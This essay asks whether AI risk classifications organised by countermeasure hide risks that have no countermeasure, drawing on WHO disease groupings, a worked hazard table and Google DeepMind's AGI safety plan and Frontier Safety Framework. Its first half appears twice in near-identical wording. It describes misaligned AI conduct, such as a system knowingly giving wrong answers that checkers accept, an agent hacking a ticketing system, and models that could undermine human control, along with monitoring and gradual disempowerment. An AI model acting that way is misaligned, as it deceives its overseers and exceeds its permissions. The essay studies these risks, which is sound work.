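# Do AI risk classifications built around mitigations hide risks that have no mitigation?

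## What it means to sort risks by their countermeasures

A risk classification groups the ways something could go wrong so that people can compare them and divide the work of prevention. Researchers, companies and governments have drawn up a growing number of these schemes for artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sorts AI systems by level of risk, and a public database called the AI Risk Repository collects risks from many earlier lists. The companies that build the most capable models publish their own schemes in frontier safety frameworks, which are documents that set out how a company will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models.

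Many AI risk classifications start from the harm or its cause, while others start from the countermeasure. Those that start from the countermeasure put two risks together because one countermeasure deals with both, or leave a risk out until someone can measure it and guard against it. This is convenient for the people who have to build the countermeasures, but it is less clear where a risk that nobody knows how to counter would go.

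### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from older work on product and industrial safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards organisations for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A pan of hot oil on a stove is a hazard. The risk is the chance that the oil burns someone or sets fire to the kitchen, combined with how bad that would be. The pan is a hazard whether or not there is a fire blanket on the wall, so someone can describe the hazard fully without knowing how to prevent the harm.

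A mitigation (or countermeasure, or safeguard) is an action or device that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Turning the pan's handle inward makes a spill less likely, and the blanket keeps a fire small. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the mitigations in place. The cook can still get burnt even with the handle turned and the blanket on its hook.

A residual category, which sounds similar but is different, is a class such as "other" or "out of scope" that holds whatever the main classes do not. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 831 proposed measures and has 23 subcategories. Sixteen of the measures, including "avoiding hype", fitted none of the subcategories and went into a class for mitigations "not otherwise categorized".

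### Four ways to depend on countermeasures

Some schemes group risks that share a mitigation. The World Health Organization (WHO) did this with neglected tropical diseases, which mostly affect poor people in hot countries. *Preventive Chemotherapy Versus Innovative and Intensified Disease Management in Neglected Tropical Diseases* (Rosenberg, Utzinger and Addiss, 2016) describes the two groups. One contained diseases that health workers can control by giving a safe, cheap drug to a whole population at risk, without diagnosing anyone first. The other contained diseases with no tool fit for large-scale use. People in the field came to call the groups "tool-ready" and "tool-deficient". Google DeepMind has grouped AI risks by shared mitigation too.

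A scheme can also exclude any risk that no one can measure or guard against. If a factory's safety committee recorded only complaints that came with an instrument reading and a proposed repair, its register would omit a worker's headaches that had no known cause.

Other schemes define each level by the safeguards it requires, as a building site might have a helmet zone and a harness zone. A risk for which no safeguard exists then has no level, unless the scheme adds one for it, like a zone on the site that everybody must stay out of.

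A classification depends least on countermeasures when people list the hazards first and then write the existing safeguards beside them. Engineers do this in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which they examine a design for ways it could depart from its intended working. A hazard with no safeguard stays on the list. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which countermeasures don't affect which risks appear or where they go, though a grouped scheme can come close by keeping a class for risks without a remedy, as the WHO did.

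### A worked example

A hypothetical AI company has thought of five hazards and has four countermeasures. Its staff draw up a table and mark each pair where the countermeasure acts on the hazard.

| Hazard | Securing the model's files | Training the model to refuse | Monitoring user accounts | Limiting what the model may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the model | ✓ | | | |
| A user seeks help making a pathogen | | ✓ | ✓ | |
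| A user seeks help breaking into computers | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| The model exceeds its instructions | | | | ✓ |
| AI systems from many firms react to one another and crash a market | | | | |

Suppose the staff write up the table by column, with a page for each countermeasure listing the hazards it addresses. They get four pages with six entries between them. No page is blank, so the document looks complete, but it omits the market crash. If they write up the same table by row, with a page for each hazard listing its countermeasures, they get five pages. The market crash page is blank below its title, so only readers of this version can tell that a countermeasure is missing.

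In symbols, let H be the set of hazards on the list and let C₁ to C₄ be the sets of hazards that the four countermeasures address. The uncovered set is then

U = H − (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ C₃ ∪ C₄)

which is whatever remains of H after the staff cross out everything that some countermeasure touches. Here U has one member. But if the company had compiled H by asking each countermeasure team what it protects against, H would simply be the union of the four sets, and U would be empty whatever the world was like. **The uncovered set can be computed only if someone listed the hazards independently of the countermeasures.** Adding a box marked "other" does not get round this, since something has to supply the entries for the box.

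### How much risk is left

Marks show whether a countermeasure exists. To compare hazards, the company also needs some idea of how much each countermeasure helps. The usual formula is

residual risk = initial risk × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

where each e is the effectiveness of one mitigation, meaning the share of the risk that it removes. Say the pathogen hazard starts at 100 on some scale, and its two mitigations have effectiveness 0.8 and 0.5. Then 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10. The market crash starts at 40 and has no mitigation, so there is nothing to multiply by and it stays at 40. A hazard that began at less than half the size of the other is now four times as large. A company that ranked its hazards before mitigation, or that had no page for the market crash, would not find this out.

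American road engineers do the same calculation with crashes. *Crash Modification Factors (CMFs)*, a briefing sheet from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), gives a factor of 0.70 for warning signs ahead of a curve, so engineers can expect a road with ten run-off crashes a year to have seven once the signs are up. A worked slide in FHWA's *Estimating Combined Effect of Multiple Treatments* shows that two measures that each prevent 20 per cent of crashes prevent 36 per cent together, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the crashes remain.

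The multiplication assumes that the mitigations act independently. Arrow signs and a wider shoulder both stop drivers from leaving the road on a bend, so they prevent some of the same crashes, and FHWA warns that multiplying their factors can overstate the benefit. In its slides, FHWA suggests counting only half the effect of the second measure in such cases. For the pathogen hazard, this gives 100 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 15. Even if the second mitigation adds nothing, the figure is 20, still half that of the market crash. So in this example the ranking still reverses when the mitigations are not independent, provided that the 0.8 is right.

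Independence matters far more when safety depends on many techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If the techniques all fail under the same conditions, it is one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

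### Three kinds of blind spot

The company can see that the market crash is a gap, at least in the version of its document written by row. A risk can go unnoticed in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

A hazard may be missing because nobody listed it, since H contains only the hazards that somebody thought of. Organising a scheme by hazard instead of by mitigation doesn't solve this unless the scheme comes with a good way of searching for hazards. ISO/IEC likewise takes "safe" to mean protected from recognised hazards, not from all hazards, as the public often supposes. A long list can even make matters worse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a warning from Koessler and Schuett that a taxonomy may give a misleading sense of completeness when there is little data behind it.

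Someone may have listed the risk and then set it aside under "other" or "needs further research", with no owner and no deadline. The people who listed it can truthfully say they did. Better searching doesn't help with a risk like this, because it has already been found but listing it didn't commit anyone to act.

A risk may also have a countermeasure that does not work. I think this is the hardest of the three cases to notice, because the risk's row is still marked as having a countermeasure.

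## What it means to sort risks by their countermeasures

A risk classification groups the ways something could go wrong so that people can compare them and divide the work of prevention. Researchers, companies and governments have drawn up a growing number of these schemes for artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems by level of risk, and a public database called the AI Risk Repository collects risks from many earlier lists. The companies that build the most capable models publish their own schemes in frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models.

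Many classifications of AI risks start from the harm or its cause, while others start from the countermeasure. These put two risks together because one countermeasure deals with both, or leave a risk out until someone can measure it and guard against it. This is convenient for the people who build the countermeasures, but it is less clear where a risk that nobody knows how to counter would go.

### The terms

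Much of the vocabulary comes from older work on product and industrial safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards organisations for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A pan of hot oil on a stove is a hazard. The risk is the chance that the oil burns someone or sets fire to the kitchen, combined with how bad that would be. The pan is a hazard whether or not there is a fire blanket on the wall, so a person can describe the hazard fully without knowing how to prevent the harm.

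A mitigation (or countermeasure, or safeguard) is an action or device that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. Turning the pan's handle inward makes a spill less likely, and the blanket keeps a fire small. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. Even with the handle turned and the blanket on its hook, the cook can still get burnt.

A residual category sounds similar, but it holds whatever the main classes do not, under a label such as "other" or "out of scope". *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorted 831 proposed measures into 23 subcategories. Sixteen measures, including "avoiding hype", fitted none of them and went into a class for mitigations "not otherwise categorized".

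### Four ways to depend on countermeasures

Some schemes group risks that share a mitigation. The World Health Organization (WHO) did this with neglected tropical diseases, which mostly affect poor people in hot countries. *Preventive Chemotherapy Versus Innovative and Intensified Disease Management in Neglected Tropical Diseases* (Rosenberg, Utzinger and Addiss, 2016) describes the two groups. The first, which the WHO also called "tool-ready", held diseases that health workers can control by giving a safe, cheap drug to a whole population at risk, without diagnosing anyone first. The second, also called "tool-deficient", held diseases with no tool fit for large-scale use. Google DeepMind has also grouped AI risks by shared mitigation.

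A scheme can also include only the risks that someone can measure or guard against. A factory safety committee might likewise consider only complaints that come with an instrument reading and a proposed repair. Its records would be orderly, but they would omit a worker's headaches if no one knew the cause.

Other schemes define their levels by the safeguards each level requires, much as a building site might have a helmet zone and a harness zone. A risk for which no safeguard exists has no level in such a scheme, unless the scheme's designers add one for activities that are prohibited altogether.

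A risk classification depends least on countermeasures when its makers list the hazards first and then write the existing safeguards beside them. Engineers do this in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which they go through a design looking for ways it could depart from how it is meant to work. A hazard with no safeguard stays on the list. A scheme that groups risks by countermeasure can come close to this if it keeps a class for risks without a remedy, as the WHO's did.

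### A worked example

A hypothetical AI company has thought of five hazards and has four countermeasures. Its staff make a table and mark every cell where a countermeasure acts on a hazard.

| Hazard | Securing the model's files | Training the model to refuse | Monitoring user accounts | Limiting what the model may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the model | ✓ | | | |
| A user seeks help making a pathogen | | ✓ | ✓ | |
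| A user seeks help breaking into computers | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| The model exceeds its instructions | | | | ✓ |
| AI systems from many firms react to one another and crash a market | | | | |

Suppose the staff write up the table by column, with a page for each countermeasure listing the hazards it addresses. They get four pages with six entries in total. No page is empty, so the document looks complete, but it omits the market crash. If they instead write up the same table by row, with a page for each hazard listing its countermeasures, they get five pages, and the last, for the market crash, is blank below its title. Only someone reading this second document can tell that a hazard has no countermeasure.

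In symbols, let H be the set of hazards on the list, and let C₁ to C₄ be the sets of hazards that the four countermeasures address. The uncovered set is then

U = H − (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ C₃ ∪ C₄)

which is whatever remains of H after the staff cross out everything that some countermeasure touches. Here U has one member. But if the company had compiled H by asking each countermeasure team what it protects against, H would simply be the union of the four sets, and U would be empty whatever the world was like. So the company can compute the uncovered set only if someone listed the hazards independently of the countermeasures. Adding a box marked "other" does not get round this, since the entries for the box have to come from somewhere.

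### How much risk is left

Marks show whether a countermeasure exists. To compare hazards, the company also needs some idea of how much each countermeasure helps. A simple formula is

residual risk = initial risk × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

where each e is the effectiveness of one mitigation, meaning the share of the risk that it removes. Say the pathogen hazard starts at 100 on some scale, and its two mitigations have effectiveness 0.8 and 0.5. Then 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10. The market crash starts at 40 and has no mitigation, so it stays at 40. A hazard that began at less than half the size of the other is now four times as large. A company that ranked its hazards before mitigation, or that had no page for the market crash, would not find this out.

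American road engineers do the same calculation for crashes. The US Federal Highway Administration's briefing sheet *Crash Modification Factors (CMFs)* gives a factor of 0.70 for warning signs ahead of a curve, so on a road with ten run-off crashes a year, engineers can expect seven once the signs are up. The agency's *Estimating Combined Effect of Multiple Treatments* calculates that two measures that each prevent 20 per cent of crashes prevent 36 per cent together, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

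The multiplication assumes that the mitigations act independently. Arrow signs and a wider shoulder both help keep drivers on the road at a bend, so they may prevent some of the same crashes, and FHWA warns that multiplying their factors can overstate the benefit. One correction it offers is to count only half the effect of the second measure, which gives 100 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 15 for the pathogen hazard. Even if the second mitigation adds nothing, the figure is 20, still half the market crash's figure. The reversal of rank in this example therefore doesn't depend on the mitigations being independent, provided that the 0.8 is right.

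Whether safety techniques fail independently matters far more when there are many of them. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm occurs only if all ten fail at once. The chance of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques all fail under exactly the same conditions, because nine of them then add no protection.

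### Three kinds of blind spot

The company can at least see that the market crash is a gap, as long as it keeps its table by row. Other risks become hidden in three ways, which need different fixes.

A risk may be missing from H because nobody thought of it. Organising a scheme by hazard instead of by mitigation doesn't solve this unless its makers have a good way of searching for hazards. ISO/IEC acknowledges the limit when it explains that "safe" means protected from recognised hazards, though the public often takes it to mean protected from all hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a warning from Koessler and Schuett that a taxonomy may give a misleading sense of completeness when there is no data behind it.

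Someone may have listed the risk under "other" or "needs further research" and then set it aside without giving it an owner or a deadline. The people who did this can truthfully say they listed it. Better searching won't help, because the risk is already known.

A risk may also have a countermeasure that does not work. This is probably the hardest case to notice, because the risk's row is still marked as having a mitigation. If the mitigation rated 0.8 for the pathogen hazard does nothing, the residual risk is 50, but the company records it as 10. ISO/IEC tells designers to remove a hazard where they can before they resort to guards, because experience shows that even well-designed guards fail or people bypass them. The uncertainty is greater with AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on the effectiveness of controls for the most capable systems as severely limited, because many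 of the controls are new and some have no sustained record of use outside the laboratory.

Dung and Mai made a table much like the one above, with seven methods for making AI systems behave as people intend set against seven conditions in which such methods might fail. In their analysis, which they call exploratory, all but one of the methods fail under one condition, in which a system draws dangerous lessons from its safety training and behaves differently in situations that the training did not cover. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed kind of system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives developers a strong reason to build something else. Listing Scientist AI as a countermeasure therefore does little to reduce the risk until someone funds its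 development.

A label can also be only partly accurate. Lymphatic filariasis, a worm disease that can leave people with badly swollen limbs, was classed as "tool-ready" because mass drug treatment prevents it. But millions of people already had the swelling and needed careful skin care, perhaps for life. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, classifying the disease as one for mass treatment led health programmes to neglect that care.

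### Why people sort this way, and what they neglect

The case for sorting risks by mitigation is that it helps organizations assign work, which a list of hazards alone does not. If the same refusal training deals with requests about pathogens and hacking, it makes sense to give both to one team with one budget.

Sorting risks by their countermeasures can achieve a lot, as the tropical diseases show. Grouping the diseases that respond to mass treatment let campaigners offer donors a single cheap package, and drug companies committed to donating the medicines. *World neglected tropical diseases day* cites a figure of about $300 million a year in public and private money for these packages, with an emphasis on seven diseases. Aya Pastrana, Beran and colleagues (2020), in *The process of building the priority of neglected tropical diseases*, interviewed twelve people who had worked to get the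 diseases onto the world's health agenda. One of them complained that people who speak of neglected tropical diseases often mean only five to seven of them (the WHO listed twenty when the study came out), but added that the concept had saved a lot of lives.

In *To Fully Tackle the Gang of Four, Needs-Driven R&D Is Essential*, Torreele, Royce and colleagues (2006) objected early on that a strategy built around existing drugs did not fit sleeping sickness, Chagas disease or Buruli ulcer, which lacked adequate tests or treatments and needed research first. Ten years later, Rosenberg and colleagues reported that advocates for the "tool-deficient" diseases had found it harder to attract resources, and speculated that the labels were partly to blame. This is hard to confirm, because diseases that are costly and difficult to manage would probably attract less money under any labels. The WHO also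 named every one of these diseases, so the labels did not hide them.

In *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979, reissued in 2018 as *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis*), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky makes an argument that some of this neglect is proper. "A difficulty is not necessarily a problem", he writes in the first chapter. It becomes one only if he can do something about it and the attempt is worth his while. He calls his inability to go to Mars a longing, and writes that a problem in policy analysis "cannot exist apart from a proposed solution". On this view, a government office that fills its agenda with things it cannot change is wasting its time.

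This is sound advice for choosing the week's work, but it would be a bad rule for deciding what goes on a list of hazards, because what people can do changes and they need to know where to look for the next thing to try. Yaws, a bacterial skin disease, belonged to the "tool-deficient" group until researchers showed that mass treatment with an oral antibiotic cures almost all cases, though the bacterium itself had not changed. Wildavsky's test is also easier to pass than it looks, because an organisation can research a problem it can't yet solve. Torreele and colleagues had no cure to offer for Chagas disease, but they proposed paying for the search for one. A scheme that admits only risks with a working safeguard is therefore stricter than Wildavsky's test.

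### Four tests

Whether a given scheme hides risks without a countermeasure comes down to four questions:

1. Does a risk without a countermeasure have a place in the scheme?
2. Does the scheme name particular risks of that sort, or only provide an empty box for them?
3. Does anything happen to a risk because the scheme names it?
4. Does anyone have the job of finding new ones?

The WHO's grouping passes the test of place, because it had a separate class for "tool-deficient" diseases, and the test of naming, because that class included Chagas disease and the others. Its record on action is poor, whatever the mix of reasons. It was also slow to search for new entries. Some of the people Aya Pastrana and colleagues interviewed found it unclear how a disease got onto the WHO's list, and only in 2016 did an advisory group recommend that the organisation develop a process for adding one.

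## Google DeepMind's four risk areas, grouped by shared mitigation

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper considers a form of AGI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It defines severe harm as incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity, which excludes a fatal self-driving car crash because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. Developers can deal with most harms by releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear, but they cannot wait for the first case of severe harm before acting.

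Shah and colleagues start their plan by grouping pathways to harm that call for "similar mitigation strategies." Unlike headings such as cyber attack or loss of control, which sort risks by harm, their four headings don't specify what kind of harm occurs.

| Area | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure |
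| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The system gives confident answers that human checkers accept, though it knows they are wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm through a short run of outputs, without knowing that they would be harmful | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that it did not know needed maintenance, and causes an outage |
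| Structural risks | Harm arises among many people, organisations or AI systems, and a change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it | AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, and humanity gradually loses control |

The same harm, such as a blackout, can fall into any of the four areas. It is misuse if a hacker causes it with an AI system's help, misalignment if the system cuts the power knowing that its developer would object, and a mistake if the system overloads a line without knowing that this will cause a blackout. Competition could also lead every electricity company to let AI run its network with less and less spare capacity, until one hot week brings down the whole grid. That blackout is structural because a single company that kept more in reserve would have lost money without preventing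 it.

### Who has bad intent?

In misuse, the adversary is the user, so the developer can vet customers, refuse dangerous requests and keep thieves away from the model's files. These measures don't help much with misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system. The developer then has to train the system differently, and limit and monitor what it does. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system asked to book cinema tickets that hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people have already taken. Screening customers would not prevent this, because the customer did nothing wrong.

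"Bad intent" is only a loose description of misalignment. Under the full definition, harm counts as misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training and someone could in principle find it there, even if the system could not put it into words. A loan model that rejects minority applicants because of a learned bias is misaligned in this sense, although few people would call it hostile. By contrast, a joke about death told to a user who happens to be at a funeral is a mistake, because the system could not have known about the funeral. Developers can use this distinction to decide whether to look for the fault in the system or in its surroundings.

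Grouping by mitigation can also split up a harm that others treat as one subject. The first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by Bengio and others, covers three forms of loss of control. Someone may deliberately cause an AI to escape control, an AI may escape without anyone having wanted it to, or people may passively let control slip away. Shah and colleagues assign these to misuse, misalignment and structural risks respectively. They put deliberate release under misuse because stopping a person who wants to set an AI system loose has more in common with stopping terrorists who want to use one to make weapons than with stopping a system that escapes by itself. As a result of the split, the two active forms of loss of control get a research programme but the passive form does not.

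### Where the research effort goes

About fourteen pages of the plan deal with countering misuse and nearly forty with misalignment. Mistakes get roughly two pages and structural risks one.

To counter misuse, the developer works out how an attacker could use a model to cause severe harm, then tests whether the model has the abilities needed. If it does, the developer adds the safeguards described above and has a team try to break them. Shah and colleagues want this team to work separately from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots.

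Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is training, which is difficult because people may be unable to judge the work of a system more capable than they are. A possible solution is to have two copies of the system point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The second assumes that training has failed, so the developer treats the system like an untrusted employee, with narrow permissions and constant monitoring. Shah and colleagues call misalignment an open problem and accept that effective oversight of a superhuman system may be impossible.

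So under this scheme, a risk can receive attention before it has a working countermeasure, but only if an AI developer can pursue research that might help with many cases at once.

Mistakes, by contrast, are left out because existing countermeasures seem good enough. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and note that severe harm from human mistakes is already extremely unlikely. Defences strong enough to stop an attacker should also stop a mistake. Shah and colleagues recommend making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, deploying them in stages, and using "shields" that check an action before the system carries it out. Engineers used a shield to keep conditions within safe limits in data centres cooled by an AI system.

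Google DeepMind names two settings where severe harm from a mistake is most plausible. An AI system doing original science might invent something catastrophic without realising it, and armed forces under competitive pressure might deploy AI despite the danger. These exceptions weaken the plan's argument more than Google DeepMind acknowledges. A shield can block only what somebody already knows to be dangerous. The plan's example of a harmful invention is mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, and scientists happened to warn about that in advance. The advice to "keep AI out of extreme situations" is hard for a country to follow if it expects its rivals to ignore it. Both risks have a proposed countermeasure, but it may not work in practice.

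Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside because each often needs its own approach, and because they often require new norms or institutions, which makes them much harder for an AI developer to address. This fits awkwardly with a grouping by shared mitigation, since these risks mainly have in common the lack of a shared mitigation. Examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, surveillance that keeps dictatorships stable, attacks whose perpetrators can deny them, and the question of how to treat AI systems if they turn out to be conscious. Even a single conscious system would raise that last question, so it hardly fits the definition of structural risks as harms from many agents acting on one another. The area therefore also serves as a category for risks that don't fit elsewhere.

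The plan also postpones some risks because the abilities behind them are not yet in sight. One is goal drift, in which a system's powerful reasoning while in use changes its picture of the world and its goals, which could undo its safety training. Others are the new risks that superintelligence would bring. Shah and colleagues argue for waiting because AI abilities do not usually jump by large amounts, so researchers should see a postponed risk approaching in time to prepare for it. For goal drift, they recommend monitoring how well systems learn new things while in use, but they offer no comparable warning sign for structural risks.

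### Gradual disempowerment as a test

One of those structural risks has its own detailed literature. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling. They say economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it cannot neglect or antagonise them too much. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to answer less to their citizens, and the same could happen in a state that lived on taxes from AI companies.

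Competition would drive the change. A firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that lets AI decide, and countries face similar pressure from each other. Kulveit and colleagues add that fixing a problem in one area can cause harm in another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, for example, they become dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Eventually, people could be unable to meet even their basic needs. Each step might look like an ordinary business decision, and each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked.

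That last feature makes the risk structural in Google DeepMind's scheme. It is not misuse, because no user intends harm. It is not misalignment, because the systems follow their developers' intentions, and the process takes far too long to count as a mistake. Shah and colleagues list it by name as a structural risk, citing Kulveit's paper, but they rule it out of scope and leave the development of approaches to future work.

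Gradual disempowerment is also an unmitigated risk by the definition used here. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. They suggest starting by measuring how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. They also propose limits on the influence AI can accumulate, stronger human control over institutions, and research into aligning whole societies of people and machines. Some of this is research that an AI company could fund or supply data for, even if it could not carry out the other proposals alone.

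Shah and colleagues openly acknowledge the gap. They write that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive and do not amount to a categorisation. They list the lack of work on structural risks among the plan's limitations, and call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical side. They also argue that the technical work will help indirectly, because if developers can align a model to any target, governments can require targets that serve the public.

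This last argument is partly right, since a rule about how AI systems must behave is of little use if nobody can make them follow it. But it assumes a government willing and able to impose such rules. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which governments are among the institutions that drift away from human interests, and conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Better alignment might even speed up the handover, because people delegate more readily to systems they trust.

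The scenario is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including Kulveit's, says they share the assumption that AI progress will be uninterrupted. Another objection is that past technologies have usually left people better off, to which Kulveit's group replies that human work was still necessary then. But the scenario doesn't have to be probable to test the classification, because Google DeepMind's researchers took it seriously enough to list.

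*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies risks by pathway instead, and gives *gradual loss of control* its own entry. The entry's flowchart runs from widespread use of AI, through the loss of human jobs, to people who cannot afford to live. According to the entry, much of the risk management would have to happen "downstream", in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. This is close to what Shah and colleagues concluded, so the separate entry did not produce a countermeasure, though its flowchart shows steps at which someone could look for one.

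### Where the structural category came from

The structural category grew out of an objection to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, as was common in 2019. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. The obvious remedies are then to restrain the person or repair the system, but these may leave the risk much as it was if the cause lies further back, in the pressures that everyone was under. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

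Their historical example is the railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but on this account the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence. If it helped one country track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

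Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2025 plan, which cites the 2019 article in its account of structural risks. The criticism succeeded in that structural risks now have a heading. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe also argued that structural pressures cause harms that look like plain accidents, and a separate heading does not address that point. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

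In the four-area scheme this crash would probably not count as structural, because one engineer could have prevented it by leaving the brake on. Shah similarly wrote in the LessWrong discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The crash would more naturally count as a mistake, which the plan relies on safety engineering to deal with. But the emergency brake was safety engineering, and it was disabled because of competition. One car crash is far from severe harm, but the same pressure could weaken the safeguards that justify leaving mistakes out of the plan. For this reason, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers, and more work on norms and institutions that bind competitors together.

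### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which bears more directly on which models Google releases, is built around capabilities instead of mitigations. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026 and was still the newest five months later, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

For each danger, Google defines a critical capability level, the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if nobody took precautions. Three of the five levels concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyber attacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches one if it has substantially sped up AI progress, and the other if it can fully replace any Google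 team working on improving AI, at about the same cost. Version 3.1 added two lower, "tracked" levels, one for weapons that could do significant but not severe harm, and one for models stealthy enough, and aware enough of their situation, that Google cannot rule out that they will undermine human control.

This arrangement can include a risk before anyone has a countermeasure for it. Google writes that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards future models will need, and may choose them only when a model reaches a critical level. If a model at that level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments. That is weaker than a promise to stop, but Google did withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI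 model over safety concerns* (2026).

Gradual disempowerment has no level in the framework, which mentions structural risks only as one of the things that a model's skill at AI research could make worse. Under Google's rules, a model that reaches none of the levels poses an acceptable risk. A model that was excellent at office work but unremarkable in the capabilities the levels cover would therefore pass, however many jobs and decisions people later handed to it. Google leaves risks outside the framework to its other responsibility practices, so the framework is not the only check. But its tests examine one model at a time, while disempowerment would depend on how much of society's work people gave to AI in total.

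Adding a structural level would not be enough if Google judged it by the same rules as misuse. When Google decides whether its safeguards against misuse are adequate, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. If they are, releasing its own model adds little danger. This reasoning makes sense for a weapons recipe that an attacker could get elsewhere. But for a structural risk, every company could make the same argument and correctly conclude that its own model made hardly any difference.

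Google has better provisions for finding new risks. It has committed to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other domains, and to review the framework at least once a year. Dragan and colleagues describe an AGI Safety Council, led by Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, that analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures. The list of domains has also changed since the previous edition, where misalignment was only an exploratory domain. It now shares a full domain with AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on loss of control, which the 2025 plan had divided among three areas.

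### Later work on groups of AI agents

Google DeepMind researchers have since returned to part of what the plan left out. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues pointed out in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) that most safety methods assume a single powerful system. They think AGI might instead emerge from many less capable agents with different skills that trade and delegate tasks. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could have a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, though none could produce the report alone. A developer that tested each agent separately might miss what the group could do. Shah and colleagues had noticed a related weakness in their defence against misuse, because it relies on dangerous abilities appearing in individual frontier models.

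Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the markets where agents deal with one another, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. They would watch for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone. The proposal covers collusion, failures of coordination and harms for which nobody can trace responsibility. Because these harms all involve many agents, the same market rules and audit trails might reduce several of them. The 2025 plan's claim that structural risks often need bespoke treatment may therefore be too pessimistic for these risks, which would include the market crash in the earlier worked example.

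The proposal does less for gradual disempowerment. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the agents' market apart from the open internet and real financial systems, and have people verify outputs such as payments before they take effect. But the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe discourages such checks, because a firm that waits for human approval is slower than one that does not. The separation would hold only if regulators could stop firms from using agents outside that market.

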